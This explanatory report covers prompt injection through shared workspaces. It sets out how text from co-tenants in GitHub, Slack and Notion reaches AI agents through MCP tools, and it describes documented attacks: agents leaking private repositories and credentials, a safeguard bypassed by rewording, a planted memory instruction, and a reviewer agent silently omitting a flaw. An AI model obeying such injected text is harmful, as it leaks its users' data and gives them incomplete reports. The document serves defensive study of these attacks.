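# Prompt injection through shared workspaces: how other users' comments, issues and documents reach an AI agent

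## What is a co-tenant channel, and who can write into one?

Prompt injection through a shared workspace is an attack on an AI agent using text that another user of the same service wrote. The workspace may be a GitHub organisation, a Slack workspace, a Notion teamspace or any similar area of an online service where several people read and write. For example, a user might connect an agent to the workspace and ask it to summarise the week's bug reports, one of which tells the agent to do something the user never asked for. If the agent complies, the author of that report has changed what another person's agent does without breaking into any system.

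### The agent and its connection

In this report, an agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools and reading their results. The fuller definition in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) also requires the system to keep state from one turn to the next and plan towards a goal. The model decides what to do at each step using its context, which is all the text available to it at that point. The context includes the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the descriptions of the available tools and the tool results so far.

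A tool is a function that a program outside the model runs on the model's behalf, such as searching messages or posting a comment. Many agents now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside systems. An MCP server is a program that offers a service's functions to agents as tools. In *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) counted 18,770 active servers in the official MCP registry. The GitHub server in their sample offered 41 tools, and the Notion server offered 22.

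The exchange between agent and server is simple, and Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives it step by step:

1. The application that runs the agent asks the server for its list of tools.
2. The server answers with the tool metadata: each tool's name, a description in plain language and the format of the input it expects.
3. The model picks a tool, going by the user's request and the rest of its context, and fills in the input.
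4. The application sends this tool call to the server, which runs the function and returns a result.
5. The application passes the result to the model, and it becomes part of the context for the next decision.

The specification illustrates this with a weather tool, which takes a city name and returns a line of text giving the temperature and conditions. If the tool read a GitHub issue instead, the returned text would be whatever the issue's author typed. A result can carry optional labels for intended audience, priority and time of last modification. There is no standard label for the author, although a server's developers can put the author's name in the text.

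To read anything private, the agent needs an integration, an authenticated connection to the service. In the usual arrangement, described in Slack's documentation for its own MCP server, the user approves the application through OAuth, a standard way to let one program use an account on another service without giving it the password. Slack then issues a user token, a credential that the application presents with its requests. The token carries named permissions, which together make up its access scope. Separate permissions cover the history of public channels, the history of private channels, and sending messages. With the right permissions, an agent can read a channel's complete message history, its threads, shared documents (which Slack calls canvases), lists, and people's profiles, including custom fields and status lines.

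The agent also writes in the user's name. Slack's sample application posts a message to a general channel "as and on behalf of the user". The token therefore determines which user the agent acts for and what it can access, but it places no restrictions on the many people whose words the agent will read.

### Direct and indirect injection

Prompt injection is an attack that makes a model treat an attacker's text as instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types those instructions into the application, like a customer who tells a shop's chatbot to ignore its rules and offer a discount. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places them in content that an agent will read while serving someone else. Chu attributes direct injection to a hostile user and indirect injection to the agent's environment, which should rank lowest when instructions conflict.

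Indirect injection also has a different victim. When a customer tricks a chatbot, the victim is the company that runs it, and the company can at least see in its logs that the customer did it. With indirect injection, the victim is a user who has honestly asked for something harmless. Nothing in their request looks wrong, and they may never see the sentence that redirected their agent.

Both kinds work because the model receives its instructions and the material it has to process in the same context. The Model Context Protocol maintainers wrote in a March 2026 blog post that models follow instructions in the content they read and cannot reliably tell the user's instructions from ones an attacker embedded there.

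Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the concept of indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (February 2023), when work on prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the person typing. They demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion engines and their own test applications, and argued that a model that retrieves outside text blurs the line between data and instructions.

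### What makes a field a co-tenant channel

Much of the early discussion of prompt injection concerned web pages, which anybody can publish and most people know to distrust. But a workspace has a login, a list of members and usually an administrator, so its contents feel internal.

A co-tenant is another user who can write where the agent's user reads. In cloud security, a "tenant" is usually a customer organisation, so two companies that keep their data with the same provider are two tenants. If one can read the other's records, the provider's separation between customers has failed, and the provider has to repair it. In this report, a co-tenant may be a colleague, whose text reaches the agent without any such failure. The co-tenant has permission to write the text, the agent's user has permission to read it, and the service delivers it as designed.

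A co-tenant channel is any field that a co-tenant can write to and an agent can later read. Comments, issue bodies and shared pages are the obvious examples. Zhang and colleagues also point to pull request titles (a pull request is a proposed change to a code repository), GitHub profile biographies and Slack user group descriptions. When an agent fetches a GitHub profile, a stranger's text enters its context next to the user's request, even though hardly anyone thinks of a profile biography as a message.

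Other users can inject instructions only through fields that hold free text, or at least text long enough for a sentence. A stranger can change the count of open issues by opening one, but cannot put an instruction in a number. The same is true of a yes-or-no status or a fixed-format identifier.

Whether a field counts as a co-tenant channel also depends on whose agent is reading it. A note in a private Slack channel counts only for the agents of that channel's members. The maintainer of a public GitHub repository may never have met the people who write there, but each of them is a co-tenant for as long as the maintainer's agent reads the repository.

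### Who can write there

The table sorts attackers by what they need before they can write anything. It shows the typical case, because the details vary with the service and its settings.

| Attacker | What they need | What they can typically write |
|---|---|---|
| Member of the public | A free account, and a repository or tracker that accepts public contributions | Issue titles and bodies, comments, pull requests, their own profile |
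| Invited guest | An invitation to particular channels or pages | Messages and files in those channels, comments or edits on those pages, their own profile |
| Ordinary member | An account in the organisation | Messages in most open channels, new pages and issues, edits to many shared documents |
| Former member | Nothing now; they had access once | Nothing new, but their old messages, pages and comments usually remain |
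| Holder of a stolen account | A real user's password, session or token | Whatever that user could write, including edits to pages that others rely on |

Zhang and colleagues rate an attacker's access on a coarser scale. The top level covers content that can be placed without authentication, the middle level requires a platform account or a role, and the bottom level requires local access to the victim's machine. This works for sorting tools by risk, but the middle level, read literally, groups someone who has just registered on GitHub with a long-standing employee who can edit the company's internal documentation. The difference matters to a defender because nobody has vetted the new user, while the employee can change pages that colleagues already treat as authoritative.

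Guests deserve more attention than their limited rights suggest, because an agent with much wider access may read what they write. A contractor admitted to a single Slack channel can read only that channel, but an employee's agent that reads the contractor's message may hold a token for dozens of others, including private ones. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied the same asymmetry in a commercial setting, where a seller wrote only the content attached to its own product and knew nothing about the buyer. Generic instructions worked because the buyer's agent already had legitimate access to the buyer's preferences and history and could fill in the details.

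Ordinary members are the largest group and have the broadest reach. Most organisations have decided to trust them, which is reasonable for most purposes. But those organisations never decided to let each member give orders to every other member's software, and nobody had to make that distinction before agents arrived. Members also don't all have the same access, since services often reserve some fields for people with a particular role.

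Text written by former members stays in the workspace after an administrator closes their accounts. An agent that searches three years of messages will retrieve a departed employee's post as readily as one from this morning, and a review of current accounts will not identify who wrote it. Former members are easy to overlook because closing an account seems sufficient, but it only prevents new posts.

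An attacker who steals an account can write under a trusted colleague's name. Provenance, the record of who wrote a piece of text and where it came from, then shows the right account but the wrong person. A rule such as "only act on text from the engineering team" gives some protection against strangers and guests, but it doesn't stop someone who has taken over an engineer's login.

An honest co-tenant can also add hostile text without knowing it, by pasting a passage from a web page into a shared document or copying a customer's email into a ticket. The name on a page therefore shows who added the text, but not necessarily who wrote it. Zhang and colleagues count content as attacker-controlled whenever the attacker can influence it, even if someone has since stored it elsewhere.

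### The threat model

A threat model states who is hostile, what they can do and what everyone else may assume. The one in use from here on follows Zhang and colleagues, narrowed to shared workspaces:

- The user is honest and asks for ordinary, harmless things.
- The model tries to do what its user wants, but instructions inside a tool's result may influence it.
- The MCP server is honest and does what its description promises. It may still pass other people's text along without making it safe.
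- The content is hostile, or some of it is. The attacker can write to at least one field that the agent will read.

The attacker can only write text in places where they have permission to write. They can't alter the model, the server or the application that connects the two, type into the user's conversation, or change what the user's token permits. This excludes malicious servers and poisoned tool descriptions, where the hostile party runs the server. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol note that such a server can label a tool read-only and have it delete files anyway.

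An "honest" server can still have faults. When it relays a stranger's comment word for word, it behaves as its developers intended, but it also exposes the model to whatever the stranger wrote. Zhang and colleagues call the property at stake context integrity, which requires something between a remote attacker's content and the model to prevent the model from taking that content as instructions.

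They also separate whether a tool is exposed from whether an attack succeeds. They count a tool as vulnerable if an attacker's text can reach the context in a form that could still work as an instruction, whether or not any particular model obeys it. They chose this criterion because success varies a great deal with the wording of the attack and the model that receives it. If one model refuses one phrasing, the channel is still open, and another phrasing or model may give a different result. A count of vulnerable tools is therefore not a count of tools through which anyone has done harm. How often agents obey is measured separately by the attack success rate, which is the share of test runs in which the agent did what the injected text told it to do.

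## How does one user's text get into another user's agent?

The text reaches the agent the same way as any other data in the workspace. One user types it into a field, and the service stores it. Another user's agent later fetches it because that user asked for something that involves the field.

### The path from field to context

1. A co-tenant writes a comment, a title or some other text. The service checks that this person may write there and stores the text.
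2. Minutes or months later, the agent's user makes an ordinary request, such as asking what is left to fix before Friday.
3. The model picks a tool, and the application sends the call to the MCP server.
4. The server asks the service for the data, using the user's token. The service checks that the token is valid and that its access scope covers the data.
5. The service returns its record. The server selects some of the fields, usually reformats them, and returns a result.
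6. The application adds the result to the model's context.

The service checks permissions correctly at steps 1 and 4. Neither check covers whether the co-tenant may give instructions to the reader's agent, because services have traditionally had no permission setting for that.

Authentication at step 4 therefore identifies the reader of the text but not its author. Stronger authentication, such as a hardware key or a token that expires after an hour, wouldn't help. It makes the reader's account harder to steal, but the comment arrives through that account without any theft.

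Zhang and colleagues argue that most of the servers they examined misplace the trust boundary, the point where a program stops trusting data and starts checking it. These servers appear to treat any valid response from the service as safe input for a model. But a real, unaltered response from GitHub can still contain text written by a stranger.

A service can also check who wrote the text. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, which works on a repository and can push code changes to it, never receives comments from users without write access, even though the maintainer who started it can read them all. GitHub (2025) added a "Lockdown mode" to its MCP server that restricts content from untrusted contributors in public repositories. Both measures filter text by its writer, which the reader's token cannot do, but they are aimed at outsiders and still let through text from a colleague with write access.

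Step 2 doesn't always involve a typed request. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes a proprietary assistant that starts when a developer puts a special tag on a GitHub issue. The application sends the issue and all its comments to the model. GitHub offers automations that run its agent on a schedule or in response to an event, and it warns that an event can bring text from untrusted users into the prompt. By default, these automations ignore events from users without write access, but an administrator can change this. An event trigger can let a co-tenant influence when the agent reads, as well as what it reads.

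### An invented example: the contractor's comment

Suppose a software company keeps its bug reports in a ticket tracker. Employees can open and edit tickets and manage labels. Tomas, a contractor, can only comment on tickets in one project. Priya, who works in customer support, has opened a ticket about failing exports, and Tomas has commented on it. Mira, a developer, asks her agent to summarise the open tickets. The agent calls a tool that lists them, and the server returns this:

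```json
{
  "tickets": [
    {
      "number": 412,
      "status": "open",
      "title": "Export stops on large files",
      "body": "A customer reports that exports stop at about 2 GB.",
      "author": "priya.s",
      "created_at": "2026-09-14T09:20:00Z",
      "labels": [
        {
          "name": "export",
          "description": "Problems with saving or sending files"
        }
      ],
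      "comments": [
        {
          "author": "tomas.k",
          "body": "I see the same thing with a 1.8 GB file.",
          "created_at": "2026-09-15T13:05:00Z"
        }
      ]
    }
  ]
}
```

The ticket contains eleven values, and Mira wrote none of them.

| Values | Who sets them | Can they hold a sentence? |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket title and body | Priya, or any employee who edits the ticket | Yes |
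| Label name and description | Any employee | Yes, though the name may have to be short |
| Comment body | Tomas | Yes |
| The two author names | The account holders | Rarely, since most services restrict usernames |
| Status | Any employee, from a fixed list | No |
| Ticket number and the two timestamps | The tracker | No |

People other than Mira can set eight of the eleven values, and five of those eight can hold a sentence. Tomas controls one of those five, even though he has the fewest rights of anyone involved.

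Tomas's comment is harmless, but if he had written an instruction instead, the result would have had the same structure and Mira's token would have passed the same check. Mira didn't mention Tomas or ticket 412, and may not know either exists. Her agent fetched the comment because the ticket was open. If the tracker held forty open tickets with five comments each, the same request would fetch two hundred comments, written by anyone allowed to comment.

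### What the server keeps and what it leaves out

Nothing in the result identifies Tomas as a contractor. The tracker has that information and uses it to limit what he can do, but the invented server doesn't pass it on.

Real servers make similar choices. GitHub's record of an issue includes a field, `author_association`, that describes the author's relationship to the repository, according to a GitHub client library on the package registry Hex. GitHub's own open-source MCP server includes a query for issues that omits this field, according to a copy of the code on the server directory Glama. The query fetches the issue's number, title, body, state and dates, the author's username, the names and descriptions of up to 100 labels, and the number of comments. With that query, the model receives the author's username but has to infer whether the person is a maintainer or someone with a new account.

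The query also returns only the number of comments, so listing issues this way would not have shown the agent Tomas's remark. The agent would need to make another call to read the comments, and it has good reason to do so if asked for a useful summary.

At step 6, the distinction between authors weakens further. *Confused ChatGPT* (Wang, Jha and Lin, 2026) examines third-party apps that run inside a ChatGPT conversation and connect to it through MCP servers. The attacker in their study controls one of the apps and is not a hostile co-tenant, but their description of the context applies to both threats. Each message has a role, and the model is trained to rank the platform's instructions first, then the user's messages, then the output of tools. They describe the context as otherwise a flat store that holds everyone's content with no record of where it came from.

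The whole JSON result therefore reaches Mira's agent in the role of tool output. That role separates the result from her request, but it doesn't separate Tomas's comment from Priya's report, or either of them from the ticket number the tracker generated. The two usernames are also just text in the result.

The result also stays in the context after the agent has written its summary, for as long as the application keeps that part of the conversation. Tomas's comment can therefore affect later tasks that have nothing to do with the ticket tracker. If Mira then asks for a draft email to the customer, the model writes it with the comment still in its context.

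### Fields that people overlook

Several fields carry text just as well as a comment does but look like part of the service.

Titles are the most exposed of these. An agent looking for relevant tickets usually reads a list of titles first, so a title can reach the model even if the agent never fetches the ticket's body.

The GitHub query described above also retrieves each label's description. Writing a description normally requires more permissions than commenting, but all issues with the same label share its description, so a single edit can reach an agent through dozens of issues that the editor never touched.

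A careful agent may fetch the profile of someone who left an odd comment to check whether they are trustworthy, but that person also chose what to write in the profile's biography.

GitHub's *Script injections*, a page of security guidance, gives a longer list. It covers GitHub Actions, which runs automated scripts when something happens in a repository. Developers are advised to treat values as potentially untrusted if their names end in `body`, `title`, `label`, `message`, `name`, `email`, `page_name`, `ref`, `head_ref` or `default_branch`. The last three hold the names of branches, which are parallel versions of the code. The guidance addresses an older problem, in which a script runs one of these values as code. Unlike an attack on a script, an attack on an agent doesn't have to be valid code and can be an ordinary sentence, but the list is still useful for agents because it identifies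 values that an outsider may have chosen.

The number of such fields is growing. According to GitHub's *Issue fields are now generally available* (2026), more than 40,000 organisations have adopted custom issue fields, which agents can read and set through GitHub's MCP server. A custom field that accepts free text would be another way for one user's text to reach another user's agent, so an organisation that added one after reviewing its agent's exposure would have to repeat the review.

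*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks on agents in simulated copies of more than 50 environments, including Slack and Google Workspace. Its test cases place text in Slack messages, emails, calendar notes and even the pixels of an image. In one, the attacker splits the instruction for an unauthorised payment between an email, a Slack message and a calendar note, each of which looks harmless. The agent combines them while working through a to-do list in a document that the user trusts. Someone who checked each field separately could easily miss the attack, because the instruction is complete only when all the pieces are in the same context.

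### Tools that write can also return text

Tools that write, like tools that read, can pass outside text to an agent, though many of them return very little. Zhang and colleagues found that the tools that passed on no outside text were more likely to be ones that only write or operate a user interface, such as a browser tool that clicks a button and returns a confirmation.

Other tools that edit a record return the whole record afterwards. If Mira asks her agent to mark ticket 412 as urgent, the server may send back the updated ticket, including a title, body and label descriptions that other people wrote. Zhang and colleagues identified such a path in a Slack tool for updating user groups, which may return a description that someone else wrote earlier.

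A tool exposes the agent to other users' text when its output includes that text. The tool's name is a poor guide to this, and so is its permission to write. A tool that only posts messages may return just a confirmation or the entire thread it posted to.

### Text that the page doesn't show

People write GitHub issues in Markdown, a notation that marks headings, links and emphasis with punctuation. GitHub converts this source text into the formatted page that readers see, but leaves some of it out. The simplest example is an HTML comment, a standard way to leave a note in a page's source that browsers don't display.

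The issue record in the Hex library has three fields for the same body: `body` (raw Markdown), `body_html` (formatted) and `body_text` (plain text). The copy of GitHub's MCP server on Glama requests `body`, which is sensible because an agent needs the source to edit an issue. But the source also contains anything hidden from the page, and the model receives it along with the visible text unless something filters it out.

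Eykholt and colleagues confirmed this in a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a system, on the GitHub assistant described earlier. The assistant processed the raw text of an issue, so it remained vulnerable to instructions that the formatted page didn't show. The attacker needed only permission to view the code and open issues. The repository's owner could read the issue on the page, find nothing wrong and apply the tag that started the assistant, without seeing the extra text that the model would receive.

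GitHub acknowledges that users can hide messages in issues and comments, and it filters out hidden characters before they reach its cloud agent. For example, it says the agent doesn't receive text inside HTML comments. This brings the agent's input closer to what a person sees, but the filter doesn't remove visible instructions, which a maintainer may never read if they rely on the agent to read the issue or comment for them.

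### How much text gets through

Zhang and colleagues provide the best measurements of what MCP servers do to text on its way to the model. They sampled 177 tools from 20 popular servers, and their own analysis system flagged 143 as potentially vulnerable. Researchers then read the flagged tools' source code and ran them. At least two people judged each tool, and they agreed on 83.3% of individual judgements before discussing disagreements.

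At the source-code stage, they looked for sanitisation, meaning any explicit step that removes or neutralises possible instructions. They counted length limits as partial sanitisation, and they counted filtering, or deliberately returning as little data as possible, as effective. At the runtime stage, they called each tool with harmless inputs and recorded the data just after it arrived from outside and again just before the server returned its result.

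| Stage | Finding | Tools, out of 143 |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | No sanitisation | 132 (92.3%) |
| Source code | Partial sanitisation | 5 (3.5%) |
| Source code | Effective sanitisation | 6 (4.2%) |
| Runtime | Outside text passed on verbatim | 16 (11.2%) |
| Runtime | Outside text passed on in modified form | 88 (61.5%) |
| Runtime | Only metadata passed on | 20 (14.0%) |
| Runtime | Nothing from outside passed on | 19 (13.3%) |

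Tools in the "modified" category can still pass on an attacker's text, because the category includes tools that select certain fields or repackage them as JSON, which leaves the sentences inside intact. The server in Mira's example would belong here, and it passed on Tomas's comment word for word. Zhang and colleagues therefore count the verbatim and modified groups together and conclude that 104 of the 143 tools, or 72.7%, can carry attacker-controlled text into the model's context.

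The system flagged the 143 tools as likely to pass outside text to the model, so these percentages don't come from a random sample. But this selection can't explain the main result. Even if all 34 unflagged tools had effective sanitisation, the 132 without any would still make up about 75% of the full sample.

The mix of services is a bigger limitation for shared workspaces. Seven of the 20 servers connect to collaboration services: GitHub, GitLab, Google Workspace, Atlassian, Notion, Slack and Discord. The others include servers for web search, browser control and cloud infrastructure. Zhang and colleagues took at most ten tools from each server, so the seven collaboration servers contributed 69 of the 177 tools. The 92.3% figure covers all the flagged tools, and the rate for workspace tools alone could be higher or lower. All 20 servers are also open source and widely used, and private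 ones may behave differently.

Some tools deliberately sanitise content. GitHub announced in December 2025 that its MCP server now does so by default to protect against prompt injection, and in another copy of the code on Glama, the server passes the body of each issue through a sanitising function. But deliberate sanitisation was rare in the sample, and most of the safe tools were safe for a different reason.

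The system had also proposed an attack scenario for each flagged tool. The source code wholly or partly ruled out 38 of these scenarios, and Zhang and colleagues recorded why. In 24 cases the tool reduced the outside content to something like an identifier, a count or a status code. In 22 it summarised or reformatted the content in a way that didn't preserve an instruction. Effective sanitisation accounted for only 6, and in 9 the system had been wrong about where the data came from. Some scenarios failed for more than one reason, so the figures add up to more than 38.

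Incidental data loss stopped more attacks than deliberate defence because it is a side effect of ordinary design. A tool that counts comments returns only a number and discards their text, even if its developer never thought about prompt injection. Sanitisation happens only when a developer has thought about it, and few had. Where the researchers found effective sanitisation, all six attack scenarios failed. That is encouraging, but the finding comes from reading the code, not from testing it against an attacker who kept trying new wording.

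If a tool protects an agent only because it happens to leave out other users' text, a developer can easily remove that protection by accident. Suppose a developer notices that agents keep making a second call to find out what a ticket is about, and changes the first tool to return the full description. This makes the agent faster, but the first tool now also passes it text written by other users, even though no one changed any security code.

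A tool that returns only part of a text also offers little protection if another tool returns all of it. For example, a search might give an agent only a ticket number, which the agent can then pass to the tool that reads tickets. Zhang and colleagues analysed each tool separately, so their figures don't include routes that use two or more tools.

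## What has happened through issues, tickets, messages and documents?

Another user's text can do little harm through an agent that has no access to private data and no way to act. The developer Simon Willison calls the combination that makes injection dangerous the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to agents that review code on GitHub, but the term also fits most of the documented cases on other services.

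Security vendors found most of these cases. They chose the configuration for each demonstration and have a commercial reason to stress the danger, so the conditions of an attack matter as much as its result.

### Issues and pull requests

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack on a user who has one public repository and several private ones, and who has connected Claude Desktop to their account through GitHub's official MCP server. The researchers planted an issue in the public repository, where anyone with a GitHub account can open one. They then asked the agent to look at the open issues, as the owner might. The model, Claude Opus 4, read the private repositories and opened a pull request in the public one that revealed the names of private projects and the owner's salary and plan to move abroad. The researchers had set up the repositories for the demonstration.

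The heise online article *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the attack didn't need a bug in the server, because the agent already had access to the user's account. Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub couldn't fix the problem by patching the server alone, and recommended a rule on the agent's side that limits each session to one repository. Invariant sells a product that enforces such rules.

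Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, so an attentive user could have stopped the attack. But Invariant says many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. They might also notice nothing wrong afterwards. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026), a classification of injection attacks by academics and Microsoft's security response team, labels this attack "task preserving" because the agent still does what the user asked. GitHub's later Lockdown mode is aimed at this situation.

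In February 2026, the cloud security company Orca Security reported RoguePilot, an attack that worked without the user asking Copilot for anything. When a developer opened a GitHub issue in Codespaces, an online development environment, Copilot received the issue's description as its first prompt. Orca hid instructions in the description and got Copilot to send out the environment's access token, which gave write access to the repository. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, fixed the flaw after Orca reported it.

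In April 2026, Aonan Guan and researchers from Johns Hopkins University published "Comment and Control", a set of attacks that also aimed to obtain credentials. The attacks targeted agents that run inside GitHub Actions, which runs jobs on temporary machines called runners. According to Microsoft (2026), a runner may hold the repository's access token, cloud credentials, package-publishing tokens and keys for other services, depending on the configuration. An attacker who controls the agent may therefore gain much more than the contents of one repository.

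Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* gives the results for three agents:

- Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review put the title of a pull request into its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. Guan wrote a title that made the agent post two credentials as "findings" in a comment. Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10, or critical.
- Google's Gemini CLI Action published its own API key as a comment on an issue. Google paid Guan $1,337.
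- GitHub's Copilot agent received an issue with hidden text after an unsuspecting person assigned it the task, and four credentials left in an ordinary code push. Guan had to get past three of GitHub's runtime protections. GitHub first called the finding a known "architectural limitation", then reopened the report and paid $500.

In all three cases the stolen data left through GitHub, in a comment or a push. The attacker didn't need a server to receive it, and a firewall that blocked unfamiliar addresses would not have stopped it.

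### GitLost: three ordinary permissions in one workflow

GitHub launched Agentic Workflows in 2026. A team describes a task in plain Markdown, GitHub compiles the description into an automated job, and an agent backed by Claude or Copilot carries it out when a chosen event occurs. GitHub says it built the product with isolation, constrained outputs and comprehensive logging.

In July 2026, Levi, in *GitLost*, reported an attack on it. Levi leads research at Noma Security, which sells protection for AI agents. The workflow in the demonstration had four relevant settings:

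- It started when someone, or an automation, assigned an issue.
- The agent read the issue's title and body.
- The agent could post a comment in reply.
- The agent could read other repositories in the organisation, both public and private.

Levi's team opened an issue in a public repository and wrote it to look like a request from a sales executive who had just met a customer. The body contained plain-English instructions for the agent. The workflow started when an automation assigned the issue. The agent fetched the README files of a public and a private repository, then posted both in a public comment. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) adds that the request named a third repository, which was public but had no README.

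GitHub had a safeguard meant to prevent this, and Levi got past it by trying different wordings.

Levi writes that the attacker needed no access or credentials. The attacker needed none from the victim's organisation, but GitHub still requires an account to open an issue. The attack also depended on the issue being assigned, which an automation did in this case, and Levi says other triggers worked too. If a team started its agent only by hand, a person would have looked at the issue first, though a sales request might not have seemed unusual to them.

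Each of the three permissions is reasonable by itself. An agent that answers issues has to read them and post comments, and it can give better answers if it can look things up in related code. But removing any one of these permissions would have stopped this attack. If the agent couldn't read private repositories, it would have had nothing secret to post. If it could comment only where employees can see, it might still have fetched the private file, but the attacker couldn't have collected it. If the workflow had ignored issues from people outside the organisation, the attacker's instructions would never have reached the agent.

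The product's other protections didn't help because the leak happened through a comment. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* notes that GitHub's guidance already recommended minimal permissions, limited access to secrets, and separate "safe output" jobs for privileged writes. These measures restrict the kinds of action an agent can take, but this workflow was supposed to post comments, and the harm came from what the comment contained.

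Levi presents GitLost as a vulnerability in GitHub's product, while Expert Insights attributes it to excessive permissions and a guardrail that an attacker could bypass with the right wording. Both descriptions fit the facts, because a team gave the agent more access than it needed to answer issues, and GitHub's safeguard failed when the team relied on it. The README was a low-stakes target, but an agent with read access to a whole repository could have fetched other files the same way.

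Noma told GitHub about the flaw, then published with GitHub's knowledge. According to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*, instead of a code fix, Noma suggested a note in the documentation warning teams about sharing keys between repositories. GitHub had not added the note when the article appeared. GitHub didn't respond to questions from The Register, a technology news site.

Levi's published run used an account named after him and the lab, so it was a demonstration on his own repositories. In *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues*, Cross (2026) found no confirmed use of GitLost against a real organisation as of 7 September 2026.

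### Messages and documents

The August 2024 Slack AI case predates most of the agents discussed here, but it is the clearest example of one workspace member attacking another. Slack AI answered questions using the workspace's messages, and it searched public channels even if the person asking hadn't joined them. PromptArmor, which sells AI security services, showed that an attacker could exploit this by posting a message in a public channel with no other members. When another member asked Slack AI about a key stored in a private channel, it could also retrieve the attacker's message and produce a misleading link containing the key. The key left Slack only if the victim clicked the link.

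Slack first replied that members are meant to be able to search public channels, which was correct but didn't address the problem. It later released a patch and said it had no evidence that anyone had accessed customer data this way. The attacker needed an account in the workspace, so blocking outsiders' text would not have prevented the attack.

The two Notion cases were demonstrations in which a legitimate user brings in an outsider's text. In September 2025 CodeIntegrity, a security company, put hidden instructions in a PDF. When a user asked Notion's agent to summarise the file, the agent took confidential client details from another page and sent them out through its web search tool. In January 2026 PromptArmor reported a similar leak that began with an uploaded document. Notion's AI saved its changes to a page before the user had approved them, and displaying the changed page was enough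 to send the data out, so the approval step didn't protect the user. Notion closed PromptArmor's report as "not applicable".

A document can affect an agent long after the user has closed it. Chang and colleagues describe an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that began with a seemingly ordinary document about Albert Einstein. Copilot summarised it as requested, then asked whether the summary was helpful. Either answer made Copilot store a malicious instruction in its long-term memory. The instruction influenced its responses in later conversations, including ones that contained the user's secrets.

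Deleting the document after the summary would not have removed the instruction from the agent's memory. The stored memory also no longer looks like a stranger's text, because the agent saved it. This attack was also a demonstration. Chang and colleagues include it to show that a defence can miss such an attack if it only limits the immediate effects of untrusted text.

### Tests on live GitHub workflows

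A single demonstration shows that an attack can work, but the researcher may have tried many versions before one succeeded. Isbarov and colleagues instead tested a fixed set of attacks on several products. Three of the four work at Virginia Tech, and the fourth at an AI security company.

The GitInject software creates a temporary GitHub repository, installs a real agent workflow in it and submits a pull request or issue containing the attack. GitHub then runs the workflow as it would for anyone else. Afterwards, GitInject checks for effects of the attack, such as a credential appearing in a comment, and deletes the repository. When an attack aimed to produce a bad review rather than a visible leak, a language model judged the output and the researchers checked every verdict.

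The researchers ran eleven attack scenarios, five times each, on five workflows that used agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. All the workflows started automatically, without a maintainer approving the run. The researchers used the providers' configurations, except that they changed the trigger in Google's workflow so that outside pull requests could reach the repository's secrets. They argue that a project that wants fully automatic reviews would naturally make the same choice, but the results for Google apply to that setup, not the default.

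By their count, 15 of 23 combinations of attack and workflow succeeded, and every provider was vulnerable to at least one high-severity attack. The results depended heavily on where the attacker put the text.

| Model | Attacks through pull request or issue text | Attacks through a configuration file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
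| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Across the nine models, 4 of 30 attacks through ordinary text succeeded, compared with 14 of 18 through a configuration file. A configuration file, such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, tells a coding agent how to work in a project. An outsider can include one in a pull request. The workflow copies the proposed changes onto the runner without anyone having to accept the pull request, and the agent loads the file before it starts the review, treating it as guidance from the project's owner.

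In one pair of tests, an injected instruction's success depended on where it was placed. The researchers gave three Gemini models the same instruction to reveal an API key, once in the pull request's description and once in a configuration file. Each model revealed the key in all five runs when the instruction was in the file, and in none of the five when it was in the description.

In another scenario, the pull request contained a subtle security flaw, and the configuration file included a note telling the reviewer that another team handled that type of problem. Claude had reported the flaw when the file was absent, but when the file was present it followed the note and left the flaw out. A maintainer reading the review would have had no sign that anything was missing.

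Guan's attack on Anthropic's reviewer fits this pattern. He used a title, which is ordinary text, but the application had placed it in the system prompt. The configuration files also worked because the application presented an outsider's words as the owner's. Training a model to treat pull request descriptions as untrusted doesn't help if the software labels the same sentence as guidance from the project's owner.

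The low success rate for ordinary text calls for some caution. Levi's attack, placed in the body of an issue, worked after repeated rewording, whereas a failure in GitInject means only that one specific attack failed. Five runs is also a small sample, and the researchers point out that an attack that failed all five could still succeed in up to 43.4% of attempts. They reported their findings to the providers, who may have changed the products since.

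Isbarov and colleagues also repeated two of the attacks on Claude Code on GitLab and Hugging Face, two other services that host code. The configuration file attack worked in every run on both. On Hugging Face, the attack that stole a token worked in every run through the pull request's description, though it had always failed on GitHub and GitLab. A result for an agent on one service therefore may not carry over to the same agent on another.

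Live tests also found attacks that simulated ones missed. Of 14 attack routes that worked on real workflows, AgentDojo predicted 4, and InjecAgent and ToolEmu predicted none. These three benchmarks imitate an agent's tools but don't reproduce the credentials and files that a real runner holds, so an agent that followed the injected instructions had nothing to leak. The benchmarks weren't designed for that setting, but a team that relied on them to approve a GitHub agent would have underestimated the risk.

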